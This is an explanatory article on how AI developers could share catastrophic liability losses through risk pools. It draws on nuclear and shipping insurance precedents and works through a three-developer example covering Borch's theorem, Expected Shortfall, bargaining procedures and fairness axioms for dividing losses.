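# Sharing a common risk among several parties, and dividing losses in AI liability pools

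## What a risk pool is, and the case used throughout

A risk pool is an agreement among several parties, made in advance, to share the losses that fall on any of them. Shipowners have pools for oil spills and other harm to third parties, American nuclear operators have one for reactor accidents, and Caribbean governments have one for hurricanes and earthquakes. Every pool needs a sharing rule, which is a function that takes the members' losses and sets a payment for each member, with the payments adding up to the total loss. One example is splitting the total equally. Economics, actuarial science and social choice theory (the study of how groups turn individual judgements into joint decisions) all have results about what such rules can achieve. Most of the difficulty arises because members differ in how risky they are and in how much they can afford to lose.

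Sharing risk has become a practical question for advanced AI because one accident could cost more than a single firm or insurer can pay. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its prospectus also warned that a catastrophe could exceed insurance capacity (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues 2026) both propose that the leading developers insure one another.

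### From joining to payment

A member usually first pays a premium, which is due before the year's losses are known. The pool may also have the right to demand an assessment, or call, which is a payment that members owe only after a loss has occurred.

American nuclear operators pay both before and after an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors, gives the amounts in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The owner of each reactor site buys $500m of private liability insurance, at an average premium of about $1.1m in 2025 for a site with one reactor. If an accident costs more than $500m, every operator owes a share of the excess, up to about $158m for each reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, these payments could total about $15bn. An accident costing $2bn would therefore take $500m from the insurers and $1.5bn from the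 operators, or about $15.8m for each reactor, however far it is from the accident.

Official texts also call the second payment a premium. The Congressional Research Service (2025) uses the term "retrospective premiums", and the regulation, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal rules), uses "deferred premium charges". Both terms refer to assessments. The distinction from ordinary premiums matters because a pool already holds those when an accident happens, while an assessment is a promise worth only what members can pay when the pool bills them.

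Shipowners do things differently. They insure their liabilities through mutuals, a mutual being an insurer that the parties it insures own. Twelve of these associations, known as clubs, together cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to one of them, the American Club. A mutual has no outside shareholders to absorb a mistake in pricing, so one member's discount is another member's surcharge. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023), the contract among the clubs, states this near the top: any under-contribution by one member "must be made good by over-contribution by the other insured". (P&I stands for protection and indemnity, the trade's name for this kind of cover.)

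The clubs therefore have rules for joining and leaving. A club that wants to insure a ship from another club must first ask for the owner's record, since claims can take years to surface and the old club knows the risk best. An owner who leaves can pay a release call, a sum that frees them from most later calls on years whose accounts are still open.

A loss is divided into layers, each a band between two amounts that a particular payer covers. The lowest layer is the retention, which the party that caused the loss pays itself. Among the clubs, the one that brings the claim pays the retention, which is $10m per claim for 2026/27 (UK P&I Club, 2025). The clubs pool the next $90m. Above $100m they rely mainly on reinsurance, in which an outside company takes on part of an insurer's or pool's losses in return for a premium. With an extra cover on top, this protection reaches $3.35bn. Any amount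 above that falls back on the clubs, which may then have to send their shipowners a further call.

A $60m claim falls entirely within the lower layers, so no reinsurer pays any of it. The club whose ship did the damage pays the first $10m as its retention. Under the formula that the American Club describes, all the clubs share the next $40m according to their tonnage, premium and claims record. The club that brings the claim also pays 7.5% of the last $10m, or $0.75m, and all the clubs share the other $9.25m by tonnage alone.

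Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, distinguish two ways a newcomer can make a pool more valuable. The first is diversification, in which the newcomer's losses partly average out with the other members' because they are not perfectly correlated. The second is capacity, meaning a willingness to carry some of the existing risk more cheaply than the present members can. A reinsurer supplies capacity, which an ordinary member may not, without bringing any new ships, reactors or models into the pool.

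### Liability, first payment and final cost

"Who pays?" can mean who is legally liable, who pays the victim first, or who bears the cost in the end. These can be three different parties. Suppose a hospital uses a developer's AI model to plan treatment, and patients are harmed. A court may hold the hospital liable. The hospital's insurer pays the patients, then recovers the money from the developer, which shares the cost with the other members of its pool.

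Legislators sometimes impose exclusive liability, which channels every claim for a certain kind of harm to one designated party and shields the others in the supply chain. Trout and colleagues point out that this typically determines only whom victims may sue. The designated party can usually still seek reimbursement from the others.

Insurers can also start paying decades before their legal liability is settled. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, who returned several thousand dollars they had not spent. The last of the litigation ended in 2003. According to the NRC, the insurers paid about $71m of the $140m available in the first layer, so the loss never reached the layer that the operators share.

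A sharing rule concerns only how the members of a pool divide the final cost. A family waiting for compensation has little reason to care about that division as long as someone pays promptly and in full, but the members' own incentives depend heavily on it.

### Three developers

Suppose three AI developers, A, B and C, are considering forming a pool. Each faces one possible loss of $12bn in a given year. Unless stated otherwise, the losses are independent, so an accident at A doesn't change the chance of an accident at B. All the figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any real company.

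| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $12bn loss in a year | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Expected loss | $0.12bn | $0.24bn | $0.36bn |
| Standard deviation of the loss | $1.19bn | $1.68bn | $2.05bn |
| Most the developer can pay | $40bn | $20bn | $7bn |
| Risk tolerance, as a ratio | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. For A, that is 1% of $12bn plus 99% of nothing, or $0.12bn. This is A's average annual loss over a very long run of years; in any single year, A loses either $12bn or nothing. The three developers' combined expected loss is $0.72bn a year.

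C is the member most likely to have an accident and least able to pay for one. It could pay only $7bn of a $12bn judgment, leaving the victims $5bn short, which makes C what lawyers call judgment-proof. Trout and colleagues expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and regard much larger ones as almost uninsurable. A single $12bn accident is just large enough to cause that strain, and three in one year would cost $36bn.

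### What pooling does to A's yearly cost

Two numbers matter to A here: its average cost and the spread around that average. Variance is the usual measure of spread. Take the distance of each possible outcome from the expected value, square it, and average the squares according to their probabilities. For A on its own, in billions of dollars:

0.01 × (12 − 0.12)² + 0.99 × (0 − 0.12)² ≈ 1.43

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which brings the measure back into dollars: about $1.19bn.

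Now let the three developers split every loss equally. The variances of independent losses add up, so the variance of the pool's total loss is 1.43 + 2.82 + 4.19, or about 8.44. A pays a third of the total, and taking a third of an uncertain amount divides its variance by nine. A's variance comes to 0.94 and its standard deviation to $0.97bn. The probabilities behind those figures are easier to picture:

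| A's payment in a year | A alone | A in an equal three-way split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 94.11% |
| $4bn | 0 | 5.78% |
| $8bn | 0 | 0.11% |
| $12bn | 1% | 0.0006% |

A has exchanged a 1% chance of a ruinous bill for a roughly 6% chance of a bill that is nearly always $4bn. It would pay the full $12bn only if all three developers had accidents in the same year, and the chance of that is about six in a million.

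But this is a poor deal for A as it stands. A's expected cost has doubled, from $0.12bn to $0.24bn, because it now pays a third of everybody's losses and its partners have more losses than it does. The standard deviation of its cost has fallen by only about 19%. If both partners had been exactly like A, its standard deviation would have fallen to $0.69bn and its expected cost would have stayed at $0.12bn.

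The remedy is to separate two decisions, as Blier-Wong and Lauzier do: who bears which uncertain losses, and which premiums or side payments make that division acceptable. If C pays A a fixed $0.12bn every year, A's expected cost returns to $0.12bn, C's rises to $0.36bn, and B's stays at $0.24bn. Each developer then has the same expected cost as it had alone. Because the payment is fixed, it doesn't change the standard deviation of anyone's costs, which is $0.97bn for each developer in the pool, compared with $1.19bn for A, $1.68bn for B and $2.05bn for C alone. Victims also benefit. C's share of one accident is now $4bn, which it can pay, and its share exceeds its $7bn limit only if at least two accidents happen in one year. The chance of that is about 0.11%, compared with a 3% chance of C falling short on its own.

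The benefit of pooling depends heavily on accidents being independent. If a single flaw caused accidents at all three developers at once, each would owe $12bn under the equal split, the same as without a pool.

A smaller spread benefits a member only if it is risk averse, meaning that it prefers a certain cost to an uncertain one with the same expected value. A risk-neutral member looks only at the expected value. If A is risk averse, it would pay more than $0.12bn a year to remove a 1% chance of losing $12bn. How much more depends on its risk tolerance, a measure of how much risk a party will bear for a given reward. The 4:2:1 ratio of risk tolerances means roughly that, if all three members could take a stake in the same gamble on the same terms, A would choose a stake twice the size of B's and four times the size of C's.

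Blier-Wong and Lauzier define risk aversion using a risk measure, the function by which an institution assigns a money cost to an uncertain loss. They count the institution as risk averse when that function is convex, meaning that it never assigns a mixture of risks a higher cost than the average of the costs it would assign to them separately. An equal split is such a mixture, made up of one third of each of A's, B's and C's risks.

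The worked case assumes that all three developers are risk averse, which is open to doubt. Trout treats firms as typically risk neutral and mostly sets the matter aside. That seems right for modest losses, since shareholders who own many companies can absorb a bad year at one of them. Risk neutrality is harder to believe for a loss that would take 60% of what B can pay and exceed what C can pay. Insurers and banks also face capital charges that depend on their worst outcomes, which gives them a reason to avoid widely varying outcomes whatever their shareholders think.

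### What members may ask of a sharing rule

An equal split with a side payment is one of many possible arrangements, and members can judge them by at least six standards. A rule is efficient if no other division of the risk would help one member without hurting another. It is fair if each member pays in some defensible proportion to the risk it brings. It is stable if no member or group of members would do better by leaving, and existing members do not lose when a new one joins. The rule should give every member a reason to take care. It should also give no member a reason to misreport its risk or losses. Finally, members must be able to agree on the rule even if they disagree about the probabilities or about what fairness means.

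Some of these demands conflict. The equal split cuts A's bill for its own accident from $12bn to $4bn, which is the purpose of the pool, but it also removes two thirds of A's financial reason to prevent the accident. Fairness can also conflict with stability. Blier-Wong and Lauzier show that existing members can end up worse off when the pool admits someone new, even if every member is charged exactly the loss it is expected to bring, which seems fair.

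## Efficiency: who should bear how much of the risk

Under the equal split, C pays as much as A, although C can bear far less. To calculate the cost to the pool, we can assume risk tolerances of $8bn for A, $4bn for B and $2bn for C, in keeping with the 4:2:1 ratio. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, reports that the decision analyst Ronald Howard, interviewing top executives, typically found tolerances of about one-sixth of a firm's book equity. By that rule, the three developers would have book equity of $48bn, $24bn and $12bn.

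A utility function assigns a number to each level of wealth a party might have. Its slope, the marginal utility, measures how much one more dollar would be worth to that party at that level. The simplest risk-averse form is exponential utility, u(w) = −e^(−w/τ), where w is wealth and τ is the risk tolerance. Under this function, an extra dollar is worth e^(y/τ) times as much to a firm in a year when it has to pay y as in a year when it pays nothing.

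The equal split isn't Pareto optimal, because A and C can both gain from a trade that leaves B unaffected. Under the equal split, one accident costs each developer $4bn, which makes a dollar worth 1.65 times its usual value to A, 2.72 times to B and 7.39 times to C. A could agree to pay one dollar more, and C one dollar less, in any year with exactly one accident (a 5.8% chance). In return, C would pay A a small fee in any year without an accident (94.1%). A gains if the fee is above about 10 cents, and C gains if it is below about 45 cents.

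### Borch's theorem

The general result comes from the Norwegian economist Karl Borch. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, studied insurers that exchange parts of their risks with one another. Call each complete outcome of the year a state of the world, such as "B has an accident, A and C do not". Borch's theorem is that a division of risk is Pareto optimal exactly when there are positive weights k, the same in every state, for which

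k_A u_A′(w_A − y_A) = k_B u_B′(w_B − y_B) = k_C u_C′(w_C − y_C)

Here w is a member's wealth, y is its payment in that state, and u′ is its marginal utility. In other words, the ratio of any two members' marginal utilities must be the same in every state. Under the equal split, the ratio of C's marginal utility to A's is 1 in a quiet year and about 4.5 after an accident, which is why they could trade.

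*Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Syndicate; Existence, Uniqueness and Characterization* (Aase, 1993) sets out the derivation. When members are risk averse, every Pareto optimal rule maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. Expected utility is a sum over states, so if all members use the same probabilities, the pool can find the best division for each state separately. Within one state, shifting a dollar of payment from C to A changes the weighted sum by k_C u_C′ − k_A u_A′. At the best division no such shift can help, so this difference must be zero for every pair of members.

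Once the weights are fixed, the payments in a state depend only on the total loss, because they have to add up to it. Whose accident it was makes no difference. Aase describes how the members could hand all their losses to a clerk, who looks only at the total and bills each member by formula. Borch called this *non olet* ("it does not smell"), after the emperor Vespasian's remark about money from a tax on urinals.

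*Optimal Risk Exchanges* (Buhlmann and Jewell, 1979) points out that the form of an efficient agreement depends on members' attitudes to risk, not on the probabilities of the various losses. A developer that halves its accident rate may deserve a better price, but efficiency gives no reason to change its share of the losses.

### Shares that follow risk tolerance

With exponential utility the condition is easy to solve. Taking logarithms gives, for each member i and total loss S,

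y_i = τ_i / (τ_A + τ_B + τ_C) × S + c_i

where the c's are fixed side payments that add up to zero. A's tolerance is 8 out of 14, so A bears 4/7 of every loss, B bears 2/7 and C bears 1/7. After a single $12bn accident they pay $6.86bn, $3.43bn and $1.71bn. Each payment is 86% of the payer's tolerance, so a dollar is now worth 2.36 times its usual value to all three, and no trade is left.

In "The Theory of Syndicates" (Econometric Society, 1968), Robert Wilson took the idea further by studying when a syndicate, a group that chooses risks jointly and divides the results, can act like a single decision-maker. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989) summarise the favourable case in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*. If all members have exponential utility, or all have power functions with the same exponent, they should share every risk in constant proportions after fixed side payments.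 With exponential utility, the group's risk tolerance is the sum of its members', so A, B and C together should judge a new risk as one firm with a tolerance of $14bn would.

Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that, outside these families, there will be pairs of gambles that a group would reject separately but would accept if a coin toss decided between them. This happens because each gamble suits different members, and the toss balances their interests. Such a group can't decide whether to take on a risk before it has decided who will bear it.

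The table below compares three arrangements before any side payments. Each entry is the certain yearly cost that a developer would find as bad as its uncertain payment, L. It equals τ × ln E[e^(L/τ)], where E is the expected value. The figure for C alone assumes that C would somehow pay its $12bn in full.

| Risk-adjusted yearly cost, $bn | No pool | Equal split | Shares by tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
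| A | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| B | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| C | 5.14 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Total | 6.71 | 1.43 | 1.12 |

Pooling itself produces most of the gain. Setting shares by risk tolerance instead of equally saves about another $0.31bn a year, but it more than doubles A's cost, so A has to be compensated.

A now bears an expected $0.411bn of the pool's losses a year, B $0.206bn and C $0.103bn. To return each party to the expected cost it had alone, C pays a fixed $0.257bn a year, B pays $0.034bn, and A receives the total of $0.291bn. A should still refuse those terms, because its expected cost is unchanged at $0.12bn while the standard deviation of its cost has risen from $1.19bn alone to $1.66bn. With a risk tolerance of $8bn, A would need to receive at least $0.367bn a year to come out even, which B and C could pay and still be far better off. The parties would have to bargain over how much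 more than that minimum A receives.

So A, the safest of the three developers, carries most of every loss, including losses from C's accidents. It carries the most because a dollar of loss hurts it least. Its safety does not affect its share, which is not a judgement of blame. Safety affects the side payments instead, and C pays more than B largely because it brings more expected loss to the pool.

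Dividing losses by risk tolerance also helps when one flaw causes accidents at all three developers at once, a case where the equal split was useless. A would then owe $20.6bn, B $10.3bn and C $5.1bn, and each could pay its share. Losses don't average out across the firms in such a year, but the firms still differ in what Blier-Wong and Lauzier call capacity.

### When tolerance changes with the loss

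Constant risk tolerance is a simplifying assumption. *A fixed point approach for computing actuarially fair Pareto optimal risk-sharing rules* (Niakh, 2023) derives the general rule from Borch's condition. Each member's share of the next dollar of loss equals its own tolerance at that point divided by the sum of all members' tolerances. If C becomes more cautious as its payments approach the $7bn that would ruin it, its share of each further dollar should shrink and the others' should grow.

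*A Theory of Insurance Premiums* (Borch, 1985) gives an example with two people, one of whom never pays more than a fixed sum under any efficient rule. The other covers practically everything beyond that sum, much as a reinsurer pays all claims above a limit. Efficiency alone can therefore be a reason to cap a weak member's payments.

Buhlmann and Jewell raise a practical drawback of fixed side payments: some members must pay others even in a year with no losses. C would owe A hundreds of millions of dollars in the 94% of years without a loss. If the members require that nobody's net payment be negative, the efficient rule divides losses into layers. One member takes the lowest layer alone, the others join at higher thresholds, and the members taking part in each layer share it in proportion to their risk tolerances. Suppose that C pays the first $3bn of the year's losses, B joins from $3bn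 and A from $6bn. C then pays one-third of the middle layer and B two-thirds. Above $6bn, A pays four-sevenths, B two-sevenths and C one-seventh. A single $12bn accident costs C $4.86bn, B $3.71bn and A $3.43bn. A is compensated by staying out of the lower layers, so the members bargain over thresholds instead of fees.

### An insurer as one more member

Borch's theorem does not require a member to bring any risk of its own. Buhlmann and Jewell treat a reinsurance treaty as a one-sided exchange, in which one party brings no risk. *Pareto Optimal Centralized Risk Sharing with Multiple Agents* (Escobar and Chong, 2026) models an insurer as an extra party that starts with no risk.

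If an insurer with a tolerance of $14bn joined the three developers, it would take half of every loss, and the developers' shares would halve to 2/7, 1/7 and 1/14. As the insurer's tolerance grows, the developers' shares shrink towards zero. A risk-neutral party has infinite tolerance, so Borch concludes that it should carry all the risk. This is the simplest economic case for insurance, and it assumes that the risk-neutral party can pay. An insurer with $5bn of capital can't absorb a $12bn loss, however high its tolerance.

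### Risk measures and cash transfers

Few firms could write down their utility function. Insurers and banks usually work with a risk measure instead, written ρ(L) for an uncertain loss L. One widely used measure is Expected Shortfall, the average loss in the worst years. At a confidence level α of 99% it averages over the worst 1% of outcomes:

ES_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from α to 1

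VaR_u(L), the value at risk, is the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below with probability u. Expected Shortfall at 99% is $12bn for each of the three developers alone, since even A has an accident in 1% of years. These add up to $36bn, but the Expected Shortfall of the pool's total loss is only about $13.3bn, because two accidents very rarely happen in the same year.

Modern results on risk sharing mostly rely on a property called cash additivity (or cash invariance). Adding a certain cost c to a loss raises the measured risk by exactly c:

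ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c

Expected Shortfall has this property, and so does the risk-adjusted cost in the table above. For such measures, when members can pay one another fixed sums, a division of the losses is efficient exactly when it minimises ρ_A(L_A) + ρ_B(L_B) + ρ_C(L_C), where each L is that member's part of the loss. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (Ogaku, 2025) proves this. If another division had a lower total, the members could adopt it and share the saving in cash so that everyone gained. If no division has a lower total, cash transfers can't help, since they add up to zero.

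The efficient shares depend heavily on the choice of risk measure. If all three developers use Expected Shortfall at the same level, every proportional split gives the same total of $13.3bn, so efficiency does not determine who should bear more. If A averages over its worst 5% of years while the others average over their worst 1%, A should bear everything, which lowers the total to about $12.3bn. With exponential measures, the shares again depend on tolerance, as in one of Ogaku's examples, which resembles an AI pool. Three members first pass on whatever losses outsiders will accept, then share the catastrophic remainder. They all test this remainder against the same stress scenarios, with the same weights, but tolerate variation across the scenarios to different degrees. Each member's efficient share is its tolerance divided by the members' total tolerance.

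The benefit of adding members also grows more slowly when members use cautious risk measures. *Asymptotic Analysis of Risk Premia Under Linear Risk Sharing* (Knispel, Laeven and Svindland, 2026) studies the risk premium, the amount above its expected cost that a member would pay to remove the uncertainty. In a large pool of independent risks, quadrupling the membership cuts the premium to about a quarter if members maximise expected utility, but only to about half if they use a measure such as Expected Shortfall, which puts extra weight on bad outcomes. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a pool of them would be far too small to nearly eliminate risk in either case.

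Cash additivity is a strong assumption for a firm like C, because it means that a $1bn bill that C is sure to face adds the same amount to C's measured risk whether C is financially secure or close to ruin. The usual argument also requires that members be free to choose the transfers. Escobar and Chong show that it fails when a formula sets each premium from the risk that a member passes on, as in much ordinary insurance. Changing who bears the loss then also changes the price, and members may have no separate payment with which to compensate a member who is left worse off.

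### Choosing one efficient rule

Infinitely many rules are efficient, one for each set of weights k. According to *Problems in the Economic Theory of Insurance*, the set of efficient rules for m members has m − 1 dimensions, so A, B and C still have two numbers to settle. With exponential utility, those numbers determine only the side payments, because each member's share is the same in every efficient rule.

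Markets are one way to settle them. In Aase's model, every uncertain payment has a market price, and each member's final position must cost the same as its initial one. For the three developers, his formula gives A about $0.66bn a year, of which C pays $0.58bn and B pays $0.08bn. That is more than twice the payment that left expected costs unchanged, but both outcomes are equally efficient. Borch, however, thought that members who took a price as given would not in general reach an efficient outcome and would have to negotiate.

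Ogaku proposes a procedure for such a negotiation, adapting one from Echenique and Núñez (2022), in *Price & Choose*. The members commit in advance to the procedure and to a menu of possible divisions. With three members it runs as follows:

1. A posts a price for every division on the menu, which B will pay to A if that division is chosen. Prices may be negative, but they must average zero across the menu.
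2. B sees A's prices and posts its own, which C will pay to B.
3. C chooses a division, and everyone pays the posted prices.

Suppose the menu contains only the equal split and shares based on risk tolerance. The table shows where the money goes when every member plays its best strategy.

| $bn a year | Equal split | Shares by tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| C pays B | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| B pays A | −0.32 | 0.32 |
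| C's final risk-adjusted cost | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| B's final risk-adjusted cost | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| A's final risk-adjusted cost | 0.63 | 0.32 |

B sets prices that leave C indifferent between the divisions, because if C strictly preferred one, B could charge slightly more for it without changing C's choice. A sets its prices for B in the same way, allowing for what B will then charge C. Since B and C end up with fixed costs, A bears the rest of the total, so it wants the total to be as small as possible. C has no reason of its own to choose shares by tolerance, but if it were going to choose the equal split, A could change its prices slightly so that C chose shares by tolerance instead.

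Ogaku proves that every subgame-perfect equilibrium (in which the players' strategies are best responses to each other at every stage) produces an efficient division, and that each efficient division results from some equilibrium. Echenique and Núñez had shown this for a finite number of options. Ogaku extends it to an infinite number of ways to share a loss, and to members who disagree about probabilities.

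The procedure is better at finding efficient shares than at dividing the money. The first mover takes all the surplus above the others' average results on the menu, and Ogaku corrects this by having members bid for the right to go first. The menu also affects who gains. In the example, A moves first and still bears a cost of $0.32bn, more than the $0.27bn it would bear alone. If "no pool" is added to the menu as a third option, A instead gains about $1.56bn a year, because C's average result on the menu is then much worse. A and C would therefore have strong reason to dispute the menu before the procedure began.

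The mechanism also requires each member to know the others' tolerances, their probability assessments and how they evaluate every division. Echenique and Núñez introduce it with the example of a divorcing couple who know each other's preferences well, while the judge does not. Rival AI developers are less likely to know each other this well. The experimental evidence is indirect. Echenique and Núñez cite laboratory tests of a related procedure, in which one side proposes a shortlist and the other picks from it. Players behaved much as the theory predicts. They also cite experiments on dividing a jointly owned good, in which second movers tended to be adversarial. An adversarial C might choose the equal split just to hurt A.

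### Testing the premises

Borch's theorem in its simple form requires members to agree on the probabilities. Borch defended this assumption for reinsurers, who deal under a duty of utmost good faith and are supposed to hide nothing. Aase agrees about reinsurers but finds it less realistic in direct insurance, where buyers often know more about their risks than insurers do. AI developers lack a long claims record that would bring their estimates together. If they disagree, an efficient rule will generally depend on more than the total loss, because members will also want to bet on their differing views.

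The pool must also be able to verify the losses it shares. Pratt and Zeckhauser list difficulty of verification among the reasons why groups leave parts of their members' finances out of a sharing agreement, along with disagreement about the odds and members' ability to influence the result. A pool would probably cover court judgments against a developer but not the revenue it loses when customers leave after an accident, because judgments are much easier to verify. With exponential utility, the same shares remain efficient for the judgments as long as the losses left outside the pool are independent of them. That condition may not hold, because an accident that leads to a judgment will often drive customers away too.

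In the worked case, shares by tolerance keep C's losses within its ability to pay. Even three accidents in one year would cost it $5.1bn plus its side payment, which is within its $7bn limit, whereas two would exceed that limit under the equal split. However, C has a financial reason to stay out of the pool. On its own, it would never pay more than $7bn, so its expected cost is $0.21bn a year and its victims bear the rest of the $0.36bn. If the pool charges C the full $0.36bn, C pays for harm that it could otherwise leave to others.

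The theorem also assumes that a member's share of the losses doesn't affect the chance of an accident. Aase considers moral hazard unimportant among reinsurers, who mostly share risks that other people create, but developers would be sharing risks they create themselves. When losses are divided by risk tolerance, C, the developer most likely to have an accident, pays only $1.71bn of its own $12bn accident. The efficient rule therefore removes six-sevenths of C's financial incentive to be careful.

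## Fairness: what each member should pay

A's managers could accept that their firm is best able to absorb a loss and still object to paying $6.86bn after an accident at C. Borch's theorem doesn't address this objection, because it concerns how to spread risk efficiently, regardless of who created it. The objection is about fairness, which has several meanings in this literature. Escobar and Chong, for instance, call a division fair if the procedure behind it takes account of every member's aims exactly once. This ensures that no member is left out of the calculation but, unlike other standards, doesn't determine how much each should pay.

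### Four ways to divide one accident

Instead of splitting losses equally, members could use a proportional rule, which divides each loss according to the expected loss each member brings. A would then pay 1/6, B 1/3 and C 1/2. Ability to pay could mean several things, but in the table each developer pays in proportion to the most it can pay ($40bn, $20bn and $7bn). The last row gives the efficient shares before side payments.

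| $bn | A, one accident | B, one accident | C, one accident | A, average year | B, average year | C, average year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Proportional to expected loss | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Ability to pay | 7.16 | 3.58 | 1.25 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Efficient (risk tolerance) | 6.86 | 3.43 | 1.71 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

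A rule is actuarially fair if each member's average payment equals the expected loss that member brings to the pool, which is $0.12bn for A, $0.24bn for B and $0.36bn for C. Only the proportional rule meets this condition. *Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance* (2026) shows that, in general, an equal split is actuarially fair only when all members have the same expected claims.

A pool with equal payments can come closer to this condition by varying the cover between members. Xiang Hu Bao, a Chinese health-care pool with over 100 million members at its height, divided its claims equally among them. *Anonymized Risk Sharing* (Jiao, Kou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pool paid 300,000 yuan for a critical illness to members under 40, but only 100,000 yuan to those aged 40 to 59, who are more likely to fall ill. The three developers could do the same by covering A for $12bn,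 B for $6bn and C for $4bn. Each would then add an expected loss of $0.12bn to the pool, so equal shares would be fair, but C, the developer most likely to harm someone, would have the least cover.

Dhaene, Kazzi and Valdez (2024), in *Axiomatic characterizations of some simple risk-sharing rules*, identify the principles behind such rules. Two of these principles together require an equal split. The first is that if two members exchange their risks, they also exchange their payments, so nothing about a member matters except the risk it brings. The second is that a member's payment does not depend on which member brought which risk. If A and C exchange risks, their payments are swapped under the first principle and unchanged under the second, so the two payments must be equal.

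Anyone who rejects equal shares must therefore give up one of these principles. Dhaene and colleagues weaken the second by applying it to each member's payment per unit of some measure of its risk. This gives a proportional rule but leaves open which measure to use. If the developers used standard deviation instead of expected loss, A would pay $2.91bn after one accident and C $4.99bn. A's payment would rise by almost half even though the risks were the same.

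The measure can also be each member's loss in one agreed scenario, so the members don't have to estimate probabilities. That is attractive where there is little claims history, but the members would then argue over which scenario to use. If the three developers chose a flaw that hits all of them, each would lose $12bn and they would split the cost equally. If they chose an accident at C alone, C would pay the full cost.

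Charging members according to their ability to pay conflicts with the first principle. Dhaene and colleagues describe a rule that ranks members by wealth and assigns the largest loss to the richest. Under this rule, A would pay the whole $12bn after any single accident and would gain nothing by exchanging its risk for C's. Such a rule might be defensible in a tax system, but a voluntary pool that used it would struggle to keep A.

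Actuarial fairness is a weak requirement by itself. Even having no pool satisfies it, since each developer then bears exactly its own loss. Niakh combines it with Borch's condition and proves, under certain assumptions about members' preferences, that exactly one rule is both actuarially fair and efficient. The proportional rule is that rule when all members' risk tolerances grow at the same rate as their payments. This condition seems wrong for C, whose risk tolerance would probably fall as its payments rose.

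With the exponential utilities of the worked case, the fair and efficient rule divides losses by risk tolerance and pays A $0.291bn a year. A refused this rule earlier, and a test from Blier-Wong and Lauzier explains why. With actuarially fair transfers, every member is willing to join an efficient pool only if no member's risk premium rises. A's rises from $0.15bn alone to $0.23bn in the pool.

### Four axioms and the rule they single out

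Jiao and colleagues start from principles that a platform could apply without knowing anything about its members' wealth or preferences. They propose four axioms:

1. Actuarial fairness: each member's expected payment equals its expected loss.
2. Risk fairness: no member ever pays more than the largest loss it could have suffered alone.
3. Risk anonymity: payments depend only on the pool's total loss, whoever suffered it.
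4. Operational anonymity: if two members merge their risks, no other member's payment changes.

They prove that in a pool of at least three members only one rule satisfies all four. It is conditional mean risk sharing, under which each member pays the expected value of its own loss, given the total:

y_i = E[X_i | S]

Here X_i is the member's own loss and S is the total. Suppose the pool's clerk learns that the year's losses came to $12bn but not who had the accident. The chance that A alone had one was 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.95%, and the chance of exactly one accident in the pool was about 5.78%. So given a total of $12bn, the probability that the accident was A's is 16.4%, and A pays 16.4% of $12bn, or $1.97bn. The same calculation gives $3.99bn for B and $6.04bn for C.

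| Accidents in the year | A pays, $bn | B pays, $bn | C pays, $bn | C under the proportional rule, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.97 | 3.99 | 6.04 | 6 |
| Two | 5.41 | 8.74 | 9.85 | 12 |
| Three | 12 | 12 | 12 | 18 |

As the last column shows, the proportional rule fails because C would pay $18bn in a year with three accidents, although it could never have lost more than $12bn alone. An equal split fails the axiom of actuarial fairness. The efficient rule with side payments satisfies every axiom except risk fairness, which it fails because A would pay about $13.4bn after two accidents.

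By merging all the other members' risks, Jiao and colleagues show that a member's payment can depend only on that member's own risk and the total. The payment for two combined risks must also equal the sum of the payments for each. The two fairness axioms imply that a member whose loss is certain pays exactly that loss. Jiao and colleagues then prove that the conditional average is the only operation that has these properties and preserves expected values.

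Every risk-averse member prefers this rule to staying alone, because it makes the member's costs less variable without changing their average. With the risk tolerances assumed earlier, A's risk-adjusted cost falls to $0.14bn a year, B's to $0.41bn and C's to $1.65bn. These costs total $2.19bn, almost twice the $1.12bn under the efficient rule. The difference of about $1.07bn a year arises because this rule ignores how much risk each member can bear. Jiao and colleagues show that the rule can also be efficient, for instance when losses are normally distributed and the members who bring the most variable risks have the highest tolerance, but in the worked case the riskiest developer has the lowest tolerance.

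### Where the axioms seem wrong

Actuarial fairness depends on which estimate of expected losses is used. Jiao and colleagues point out that a pool's designer could use the average for the general population, the average for the pool's members, or a subjective forecast that allows for who will join next. These estimates can differ widely. Xiang Hu Bao's monthly claims cost 0.03 yuan per member in January 2019 and 10.14 yuan in December 2020. AI developers would have to choose an estimate without a comparable record of claims. A rule that is fair if C's accident rate is 3% would undercharge C if the true rate is 6%.

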